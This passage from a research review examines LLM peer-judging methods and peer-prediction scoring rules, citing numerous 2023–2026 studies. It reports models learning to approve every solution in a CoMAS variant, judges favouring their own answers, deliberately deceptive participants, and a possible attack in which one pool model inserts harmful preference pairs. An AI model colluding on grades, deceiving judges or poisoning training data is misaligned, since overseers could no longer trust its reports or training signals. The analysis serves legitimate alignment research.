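Hahn and colleagues trained one version with DPO and another with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses the peers' scores directly as the reward. They compared both with Sparta, the strongest of the other training methods, on 12 benchmarks. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

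| Pool | Sparta | Stackelberg with DPO | Stackelberg with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, five of them Qwen2.5 variants | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight academic models | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| Four general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

The GRPO version beat Sparta by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%. Sparta uses DPO, so the DPO version better shows what the new choice of questions adds. Its differences from Sparta were 4.6%, 1.3% and −0.5%, so much of the GRPO version's improvement may come from the change of training algorithm.

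Most results on individual benchmarks are also uncertain. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for ten benchmarks in each pool. The whole interval for the GRPO version lay above the score of every competing method in only one of the 30 cases, MATH in the first pool.

After training only on maths, a model from the second pool reportedly scored 96.3% on the MBPP programming tasks, while the best untrained model scored 63.9%. Training the pool on MBPP itself produced 63.2%. Such a large transfer from maths to programming is hard to believe, and a difference in how the researchers ran or scored these tests seems more likely.

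The larger pools were not consistently better this time. On MATH, pools of four, six and eight models reached 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%. Adding judges may help less when a few already give the pool some variety, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

The judges had little opportunity to work out the right answer, because the prompt asked only for a score from 1 to 10 and replies were limited to 64 tokens. The ordinary judge in Zhou's experiments, which accepted most wrong answers, had a similar setup. If the algorithm could not read a judge's score, it recorded a 5. On MATH, about 41% of duels in the second pool ended in a draw. Hahn and colleagues attribute the draws to maths being objective, so that two answers can be equally right. Some draws may instead have come from judges giving a right and a wrong answer the same score, which the researchers could have checked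 against the answer key.

Hahn and colleagues note that someone who controlled one model in the pool could use it to influence duels, raise its reputation and insert harmful preference pairs into every model's training data. Reputation weighting offers some protection against a weak attacker with few wins, but none against a model that first earns a high reputation by writing good answers. They call this an open problem and did not test such an attack.

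### A panel that grades its own answers

Unlike Sparta and its successor, the Panel of Peers method in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets models judge their own duels. It uses three models that answer questions about images. The models have different language components (Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B) but the same vision component and training images.

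Each model writes 15 answers to a question, and all three models score all 45. A judge gives up to five points each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the algorithm divides the total by 25. It averages the three judges' scores without weighting them by reputation. The best and worst answers form a preference pair if the best scores at least 0.85. All three models train on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

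Over three rounds of training, the models' average score on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48% to 57%, with most of the gain in the first round. The Vicuna version trained on peers' grades scored 57%, compared with 54% for a copy trained on the dataset's supplied answers to the same kind of questions. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the supplied answers were short and sometimes wrong. For four of the benchmarks, the training data included questions from the benchmark's training set, so part of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions.

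The scoring rule itself favors verbose, complex answers. The judges' instructions define five points for verbosity as "highly detailed and verbose" and five points for complexity as expert-level language. Suppose someone asks where a car is parked, and a model correctly answers that it is in spot 31. With full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but one point each for complexity and verbosity, the answer scores 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That is too low for it to become a chosen answer, whichever model wrote it.

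The researchers also tested the panel without self-grading and found "minimal impact". They suggest that the judges showed no bias because they didn't know who had written each answer. But many earlier experiments found self-preference even when judging was blind. The panel's design could also explain the result, because every answer gets exactly one score from its own author. If all three models add the same bonus to their own answers, every average rises by a third of that bonus, so removing self-grading wouldn't change the order even if every model were strongly biased.

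This comparison also tested only how well the panel selected answers, without further training. It does not show whether self-grading does more harm over several rounds of training, when models can learn to write the answers they favour as judges.

### Learning from a discussion

In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes a solution, a second looks for mistakes in it, and a third reads both and gives a score. The algorithm draws the model for each role at random from the whole pool, so the same model can fill two or all three roles. In a pool of four, a model scores its own solution a quarter of the time. The four models in the main experiment were also all copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

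The score $\tau$ is 3 if the solution is correct and the criticism unfounded, 2 if the solution has minor flaws, and 1 if the critic has found a fatal mistake. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{solver}}=\frac{\tau-1}{2},\qquad r_{\text{critic}}=\frac{3-\tau}{2}$$

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, a score of 1 does the reverse, and a score of 2 gives each 0.5. The solver gains only what the critic loses, so they can't both gain from approving bad work. The scorer receives 0 for any valid score and −1 for an unreadable one, so training doesn't directly push it towards leniency, even when it scores its own solution.

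In an example published with the paper, the models had to find the length of a copper wire from its mass and diameter. The solver made the radius ten times too large and got 49.14 cm instead of about 50 metres. The critic identified the error in the radius but then gave 49.14 cm as the correct result. The scorer correctly gave the solution a 1, but attributed the error to the value used for π, which was fine.

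After training, the models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 55.7% when they answered alone. It rose much more in AutoGen, a setup in which several copies of the model work together. On GSM8K, for instance, accuracy in AutoGen rose from 52.6% to 72.4%, although a single model already scored 84% before this training.

When one model played every role, it hardly improved at answering alone. A pool of four models did better than a pool of two, but it also produced 16 times as many training samples as the single-model run. Mixing developers seemed to help more when models answered alone, where a pair of one Qwen and one Llama model scored 56.4%, compared with 54.5% for two Qwen models. In AutoGen, the two Qwen models scored higher, at 43.2% compared with 40.1% for the mixed pair.

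### A pool that learned to approve everything

Of these pool experiments, one variant of *CoMAS* comes closest to showing collusion. Xue and colleagues removed the scorer and let the critics decide whether a solution was right. A solution earned more reward when more critics supported it, and critics earned more when they agreed with each other. The average reward began at about 0.8 and rose towards the maximum of 1.0 as the models learned to approve every solution. After training, their accuracy when answering alone was 54.1%, practically the same as before.

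In this variant, authors and judges both benefited from grades that the answers had not earned. Models can reach this result without any plan or understanding between them, because approving everything is the easiest way for judges to agree. The models rotated roles here too, so rotation alone did not prevent collusion. The pool consisted of copies of one model. A mixed pool might have resisted for longer, but the rewards would still have favoured unanimous approval.

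In another variant, a model scored the solution directly, without a critic. Rewards also began near 0.8 but fell as the judges became stricter, and accuracy dropped slightly to 53.4%. A badly designed reward can therefore make grades too harsh as well as too generous.

In the full version, the average reward stayed near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stable training. The average is weak evidence that the scores were right, because the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1 and would average 0.5 even if the scorer picked numbers at random.

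According to an automatic checker, accuracy on validation problems rose from 38.4% to 45.8% over 30 training steps. The share of approved solutions that were correct rose from 39.5% to 50.1%, and the share of correct solutions that won approval rose from 20.3% to 29.0%. Xue and colleagues conclude that the rewards became more accurate and that the models were not exploiting them.

If these figures all describe the same problems, they also give the false-positive rate. At the start, the scorers approved 20% of correct solutions and 19% of wrong ones, so their approval barely depended on whether a solution was correct. By the end, they approved 29% and 24%. The scorers approved far fewer solutions than were correct, so the judge-truth gap stayed at about −19 points. The full method therefore shows no grade inflation, but its scorers were still poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.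 Training may have worked because even a weak signal can help when averaged over hundreds of thousands of samples.

### What a direct test would need

The four methods differ in who may grade whom.

| Study | Main pool | Who scores an answer | Can a model grade itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B | The eight models outside the duel | No, but every judge is a relative |
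| Hahn and colleagues | Three mixed pools of four to nine models | All models outside the duel | No, but relatives can in the first two pools |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Three vision models | All three models | Yes, always |
| Xue and colleagues | Four copies of Qwen2.5-3B | One model drawn at random | Yes, a quarter of the time |

None of the studies measured whether judges favoured models from their own family. Higher accuracy on tests with answer keys shows that the grades contained some useful information, but a pool can improve even while its judges have this bias. None of the methods rewards judges for grading accurately. *Peer prediction*, a set of scoring rules meant to reward honest reports without an answer key, could do so, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to models in rotating roles.

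Shared errors would remain a problem even without judges. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models answer in turn, and training weights each answer based on how well it predicts the group's final answer. A mistake that most of the group repeats could predict that final answer very well.

A direct test of favouritism would need a pool with several models from each family and questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges never see. After each round, every judge would accept or reject answers by other models. Let $f(j,g)$ be the share of wrong answers from family $g$ that judges from family $j$ accept. For families A and B, favouritism is then

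$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl[f(A,A)-f(B,A)\bigr]+\bigl[f(B,B)-f(A,B)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

This is the double difference from *K-Bench*, applied to wrong answers and halved to give an average per family.

Suppose that before training, A's judges accept 60% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, while B's judges accept 50% of A's and 40% of B's. Favouritism is 5 points, and the average false-positive rate is 47.5%. After training, A's judges accept 80% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, while B's judges accept 60% of each. Favouritism has risen to 15 points and the average false-positive rate to 62.5%. The false-positive rate matters too, because favouritism would not change if wrong answers became equally more convincing to every family's judges.

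To find out whether relatives' votes cause the increase, the researchers would train several copies of the pool from the same starting weights. In a pool of three families of three models, a duel between models from two families leaves three judges unrelated to either author. One copy of the pool would use only those three, and another would draw three at random from all seven remaining models. Both would then have the same number of judges, which the comparisons of pool size did not ensure. Further copies could weight judges' votes equally, by duels won, or by accuracy on a small set of checked answers.

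As in Zhou's experiment, frozen copies of the original judges would also grade answers from every round, to show whether the answers had become more convincing or the judges more lenient. To test for deliberate leniency, the judge would also grade the same answers twice, once after being told that the score will affect a related model's training and once after being told that it won't.

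## How to reward honest grading without an answer key

An algorithm that rewards judges without an answer key can only compare their verdicts with one another. The simplest rule gives two judges one point whenever they agree.

Suppose half of the answers are good, and two judges are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right on 64% of answers and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If both say "good" every time without reading anything, they agree on 100%. Collusion therefore earns more reward than honest grading when judges are rewarded for agreeing. It is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge can gain by changing its behaviour alone, because a judge that starts grading honestly will agree with its partner less often. The *CoMAS* variant that rewarded critics for agreeing moved towards this equilibrium, as its models learned to approve every solution.

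### Paying for predictions

Rewarding raters for agreement can encourage dishonest reports even when nobody colludes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example with product reviews. Half of the products are high-quality. Raters have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A rater who has a bad experience should still think the next rater has a 54% chance of a good one. If she earns a point for agreeing with the next rater, she will say "good".

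Their remedy, which they named peer prediction, pays for what a report predicts. The rater reports only her own experience. A central system then calculates what this implies about another rater's report, and pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other rater actually said. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the other rater says "good", and a report of "good" implies a 71% chance. After a bad experience, her expected scores are

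$$\text{honest: } 0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx-0.69$$
$$\text{false: } 0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx-0.75$$

A rater earns more by being honest if the other rater is honest too. But if both always say "good", each earns ln 0.71, or about −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude, and suggested balancing the payments so that one rater's gain is another's loss and the whole group can't profit together. That removes the extra reward for always saying "good", but both raters doing so is still an equilibrium.

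The central system also needs figures for how common high-quality products are and how often each kind pleases raters. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", also from 2004, does not need this information. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, it uses respondents' predictions of how other people will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. However, Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents.

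### Subtracting chance agreement

Later rules compare judges across several items. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, credit the main idea to a 2013 rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh for yes-or-no verdicts. The rule pays two judges for agreeing on the same item and charges them for agreeing across different items. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their verdicts on answer $t$, the first judge earns

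$$\mathbb{1}[x_t=y_t]-\mathbb{1}[x_t=y_{t-1}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average reward when half of the answers are good.

| What both judges do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly, with unrelated errors | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
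| Grade honestly, then reverse every verdict | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grade honestly, with identical errors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Say "good" if the answer is longer than average | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always saying "good" now earns nothing. Honest judges also earn less when most answers are of the same quality. If 90% are good, honest judges would be expected to agree 62% of the time by chance and earn only 0.06, so it takes more verdicts to distinguish them from judges that ignore the answers.

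Under this rule, judges who reverse every verdict get the same reward as honest ones. The designer can tell the two cases apart if they know whether most answers are good or bad.

Grades on a longer scale need a further correction, because neighbouring grades tend to go together. If one judge gives an essay 4 out of 5, another may be more likely than usual to give it 5. Shnayder and colleagues found such patterns in peer grades from a large online-course platform. Their rule, Correlated Agreement, uses the quantity

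$$\Delta_{ij}=P(\text{grades } i \text{ and } j)-P(i)\,P(j)$$

and counts two grades as agreeing whenever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive. The designer needs to know only the sign of each $\Delta_{ij}$, or can estimate it from many reports. They proved that no other strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and that grading without looking at the work always pays less.

### Shared errors and other shared signals

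These guarantees assume that the items are statistically alike and independent, and that a judge treats them all the same way and learns only one thing about each. The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong when judges have more in common than their knowledge of each item's quality.

Even when all the judges are honest, those with identical errors earn 0.50, nearly three times as much as equally accurate judges with unrelated errors. Peer prediction encourages judges to report what they believe, but it rewards agreement on a mistake as much as agreement on a correct judgment. Miller and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that raters' errors are independent once the product's quality is fixed, an assumption that often fails for related language models.

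Judges who grade by length also earn 0.50, even if length has nothing to do with quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness affects every rule that uses only the judges' reports and doesn't depend on knowing how their opinions are correlated. Under any such rule, there are situations in which honest grading isn't the most rewarding equilibrium for everyone.

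The proof compares two kinds of information that the rule could elicit, where the rule rewards one at least as well as the other. The reports don't show which kind the designer wants, so the better-rewarded kind could be irrelevant, such as the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay. If careful reading also takes effort, judges may prefer an easier signal even when the rewards are equal.

Their remedy is to check a random share of grades against a trusted grader. For the unchecked grades, they compared rewards based on peer prediction with a fixed reward. The fixed reward needed no more trusted checks than any peer-prediction rule they examined, and often fewer.

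For example, suppose careful grading costs a judge 0.03 points per answer and the trusted grader is always right. Under the same difference rule, a checked honest judge earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a checked judge who grades by length earns 0. With a fixed payment for unchecked answers, honesty pays once the share of checked answers, $p$, exceeds 10%, because $0.30p$ then exceeds 0.03. With peer prediction for unchecked answers, honest judges earn more than a group that grades by length only if

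$$0.30p+0.18(1-p)-0.03>0.50(1-p)$$

which requires checking more than 56% of answers. Most of those checks only offset what peer prediction pays the group for coordinating.

People have coordinated on false reports in some experiments but not in others. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes online workers who quickly did so in a simple peer-prediction game because it paid more. Workers with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. Shnayder and colleagues cite another experiment where the problem didn't appear, in which having many possible reports made coordination harder.

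### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several "participant" models answer the same question. An "expert" model takes the place of a judge, but never says whether an answer is good. For each pair of participants, the algorithm works as follows:

- One participant's answer is the source and the other's is the target.
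- The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer. The algorithm records the probability the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
- The algorithm repeats the measurement without any of the source's answers.
- The source earns the difference between the two log-probabilities.

With source answer $A_s$ and target answer $A_t$, the score is

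$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

If the source's answer raises the target's probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the source earns 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.10, the source loses 0.92. Every participant takes both roles with every other participant, and the algorithm adds up the scores each one earns as a source. The expert can also earn a reward for accurate probabilities, but the researchers didn't use this reward in their experiments.

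The idea is that a well-informed model can help predict a less informed one's mistakes, but not the reverse. The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but many people say three. Someone who knows the answer may well guess that others will say three, while someone who believes it is three is unlikely to predict that others will say four.

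### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. In this equilibrium, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the others', which measures how much its answer reveals about theirs. The source can't increase this mutual information by altering its answer without new information.

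A second theorem lets the priors differ, as long as they come from the same distribution. Honesty is then only approximately an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't say that it pays the most. For this guarantee, the number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

$$16\,r\,\ln\left(r+\frac{K}{\delta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{c}{\epsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be associated and one on how much the priors can disagree. The number of possible answers is $K$, $\epsilon$ is the most a model can gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a four-option question with $c=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results have to be judged without the guarantee.

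### Tests over 85 domains

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including maths, law and medicine, and used the correct answers only to check the results. With Mistral 7B as the expert, larger Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher than smaller ones. Average scores also rose with accuracy across domains, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for maths but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

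Averages across a domain can hide many errors on individual answers, so the researchers also measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct, using answers from three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
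| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with the three smallest models and ordinary judging with the three largest. The 7-billion-parameter expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are always low. That explains only part of the result, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8, and the argument can't explain why the expert's correlation was negative.

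### Weak experts and strong deceivers

The most surprising claim in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* is that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. To test this, the researchers told some copies of a model to give false but extremely convincing answers. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion.

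Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The paper compares the expert to a juror. A witness adds little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, which increases the difference between honest and misleading testimony.

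When a 360-million-parameter model was the expert on Qwen2.5 3B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But the pattern has exceptions. The result was just as good when Qwen2.5 7B was the expert on the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, although the expert's larger size should have hurt. When Qwen2.5 3B was the expert on Qwen2.5 7B, the honest copy won on only 44% of questions.

Lying when instructed to may differ from deception that a model learns in training, so the researchers also tested a model that had become misleading through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They found a similar trend.

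Whether honest participants scored higher also depended on the number of deceivers. With Mistral 7B as the expert and four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

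With this smaller expert, a participant still tended to lose by switching from honesty to deception on its own, even when most of the others were deceptive. The theorem covers this kind of deviation, but the researchers state that their theorems don't cover collusion and describe protection against it as an open problem. The deceivers in these tests had no way to agree on a lie. A group that agreed on one could probably predict one another's answers better and score higher.

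### Repairing a deceptive model

For the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters.

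This training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than DPO on scores from an ordinary judge, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. This shows that a very small model can provide a useful training signal for a much larger one.

The conditions were favourable, though, because three of the four participants were honest, so an answer that resembled the others was likely to be honest too. A simpler rule, such as choosing the answer most like the rest, might have worked as well, but the comparison included only ordinary judges. The same training made little difference to a normal Llama model, so the experiment shows a damaged model being repaired, not improved beyond its usual accuracy.

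The researchers conclude that the method is robust against optimisation pressure, but their experiment applied little of it. The preference pairs were fixed before training, so the model couldn't generate new answers and adapt to their scores. The self-graded models in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment collapsed only after long training with fresh answers and grades.

### Copies of the same model

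The participants in these tests were often copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Honesty is still an equilibrium, since each copy does best by reporting what it believes, but the shared mistakes can make the scores a poor guide to quality.

In the setting of the main theorem, the score equals

$$\log\frac{P(A_s,A_t)}{P(A_s)\,P(A_t)}$$

which stays the same when the source and target change places. If there are only two participants, both get the same score on every question, even when one is right and the other is wrong. The researchers report that peer prediction often does separate an honest model from a deceptive one in a pool of two. That success must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as inconsistencies in a real expert's probabilities.

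In a larger pool, the score measures how closely a model's answers are associated with everyone else's. Suppose three copies are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and always give the same answer. Two unrelated models are right on 95%, with independent errors. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the expected scores are

$$\text{each copy: } 2(0.69)+2(0.15)\approx1.69$$
$$\text{each unrelated model: } 0.38+3(0.15)\approx0.84$$

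The less accurate copies score twice as high because they predict one another perfectly. If training used these scores to choose between answers, it would often favour the copies' shared mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues addressed the concern that the method may only reward similarity to an honest majority by repeating the deception tests with participants from three model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They found similar trends, which is good evidence that the method doesn't need an honest majority of identical models. The tests don't show how the method handles mistakes that honest models share, because the wrong answers came from models trying to deceive.

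### Does training find the honest equilibrium?

Even if honest grading is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by changing its reports alone, training may not make dishonest models honest. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this problem for two agents that give yes-or-no reports and learn from their rewards over many rounds.

They began with a common learning standard called "no regret". An agent meets it if, over time, it earns on average at least as much as the best single strategy would have earned against the other agent's reports. They proved that, under any peer-prediction rule that uses a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can meet this standard without ever becoming honest. The agents can agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores the items, chosen so that no fixed strategy would have done better.

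A narrower group of learners does better. They choose among four strategies: report honestly, reverse the report, always say "yes" or always say "no". Their choices depend only on the total reward each strategy would have earned so far, and they must eventually favour the strategy with the highest total strongly enough. Under Correlated Agreement, two such learners always end up both honest or both reversing their reports. Once honesty has earned more for both, each chooses it more often, which increases the other's reward for honesty.

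Training a language model is very different. The algorithm usually receives rewards only for answers the model wrote, and the model has far more than four strategies available. Some of them use shared cues such as length or style, which Feng and colleagues excluded from their analysis. When copies share weights, one update changes all of them, so a change that would not increase reward if only one copy made it may do so when they all make it.

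*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cites this earlier work, but its training experiment doesn't test whether repeated updates lead to honesty. Its advice on choosing an expert also depends on some known answers, since the paper recommends trying several models on a small set of questions with an answer key and keeping the one that works best. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that rewarding accuracy on such a set alone may give a stronger incentive than adding peer prediction on the remaining questions, provided the answers are trustworthy and the models can't tell which questions have them.

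## Models reviewing one another's answers

Models can also review one another without any training or reward. They may check each other's work while answering a question, or grade each other to produce a ranking. Their weights stay fixed, so no generator can learn an evaluator's weaknesses over thousands of updates. But the models can still make the same mistakes, or persuade one another to accept a wrong answer.

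### Answer, review, revise, vote

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, tested an early version of the usual procedure with three copies of GPT-3.5:

- Each copy writes its own solution.
- It reviews the other two solutions step by step and rates its confidence in each review from 1 to 10.
- It reads the reviews of its own solution and answers again.
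- The majority of the revised answers becomes the group's answer.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths word problems and one of puzzles about coloured objects.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.3% | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| One model reviews itself | 74.1% | 76.4% | 28.3% |
| Vote without review | 81.8% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Peer review, then vote | 83.2% | 83.6% | 73.2% |

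Peer review did far better than self-review, but the comparison is uneven because the self-reviewing model worked alone, while the peer group also voted. On GSM8K, voting accounts for 6.5 of the 7.9 points peer review gained over a single answer. The other 1.4 points could be chance, since the researchers used at most 500 questions per dataset. Peer review also takes 12 model calls, compared with three for a vote among three answers.

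Some reviews were too generous. One problem was to find the total number of eggs in two baskets, where the first has 10 and the second has twice as many. One copy answered 9. A reviewer that had itself correctly answered 30 rated its reasoning as correct, with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Xu and colleagues checked 600 reviews from each of two datasets by hand. Most had confidence ratings of 8 or more, but well under 80% of those were right. More rounds of review brought no clear improvement.

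Pairing different models mainly helped the weaker one. When GPT-3.5 was paired with Anthropic's Claude Instant, its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0%. Claude Instant's accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 86.0%.

### Rankings made by peers

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, used peer review to rank models. Five models answered 80 open-ended questions, and models from the same group judged pairs of answers, including their own. All reviewers started with equal votes. After each pass, the algorithm reset the weight of reviewer $r$ to

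$$\alpha_r=\frac{S_r-S_{\min}}{\sum_q (S_q-S_{\min})}$$

where $S_r$ is the win rate of the reviewer's own answers and $S_{\min}$ is the lowest win rate in the group. It repeated this until the weights settled. If three models have win rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The weakest writer loses its vote entirely, however well it judges. Sparta's reputation system relies on the same assumption that good writers are good judges.

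The weighted panel agreed with people on 67.3% of comparisons, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. It also reduced GPT-4's self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate of 85.6%, compared with 82.2% from people and 80.2% from the weighted panel. A panel with equal votes gave them 74.9%, which was further from the human figure than GPT-4's own rating. GPT-4 and Claude ended up with more than 86% of the weight in the weighted panel, so its decisions depended mostly on those two models.

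Li and colleagues also had two reviewers discuss a pair of answers before deciding. On 140 questions with expert judgments, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 72.9% of the time alone and 74.3% after a discussion with Claude, a difference of two questions. Agreement reached 77.9% after GPT-4 discussed the answers with a second copy of itself, set to give more varied output, so the gain did not require a reviewer from another developer. Discussion had a clearer effect on family preference. It reduced how often GPT-3.5 chose answers by its predecessor, GPT-3, over human ones from 72% to 62%, close to the human rate of about 59%.

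*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a contest between the models being judged. Two models answer a question, criticise each other and pose follow-up questions. The five highest-ranked other models, excluding any related to the contestants, judge the exchange, then read one another's verdicts and vote again.

For nine models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.883 without the judges' discussion and 0.867 without the contest. Arena-Hard, which uses a single judge, reached 0.857. These gains are small. In a ranking of nine, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation by 0.017, so removing the discussion had about the same effect as two such swaps, and removing the contest about the same as three. Neither removal tested the rule against relatives.

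Discussion also raised the rate of agreement between two judges from 53% to 64%, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of better judgment. But the judges had just read one another's verdicts, so agreement would also rise if they were only following the majority.

### Correction or convergence

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

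The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so a study that attributes every change to peers will overstate the peers' influence. Of the answers they kept when reconsidering alone, the copies changed 29% to a peer's answer when they could see the other copies' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

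Reading one another's reasoning improved the copies' majority vote no more than reconsidering alone did. The vote was right on 76.2% of questions at first and on 77.35% in both cases afterward. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong, while using 57% more tokens. This is a fairer test of peer review than the one by Xu and colleagues, because the self-reviewing copies also voted. It covers only one round among copies of one model, so a group of different models might gain more.

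Individual copies' accuracy on the disputed questions rose slightly, from 42.2% to 45.9%. That can happen without changing the vote if copies in the minority join a correct majority. Peer review of this kind largely repeats the original vote. In a further test with four constructed peer answers, a copy's accuracy was 14% when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

A wrong majority can mislead models more than a correct majority helps them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

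The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the split condition, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so switching to peers who all gave the right answer was the smaller change. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compares models that saw peers' answers with models that worked alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 14.2% of a model's answers endorsed something false when it worked alone. That rate fell to 9.0% when the model saw only correct answers from peers and rose to 32.6% when it saw only wrong ones. The rate had much more room to rise than to fall, but seeing only wrong answers still more than doubled it.

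Hao and colleagues told the copies most likely to switch answers to resist their peers. This prevented both good and bad switches, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

### When a judge rescues the right answer

A group of models can report a wrong final answer even when at least one of them produced the right one. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 2,450 medical questions, using copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

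| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Vote among five answers | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Five models review openly, then a judge decides | 42.2% | 10.7 |
| A judge decides from five models' pooled, anonymous evidence | 41.9% | 6.1 |

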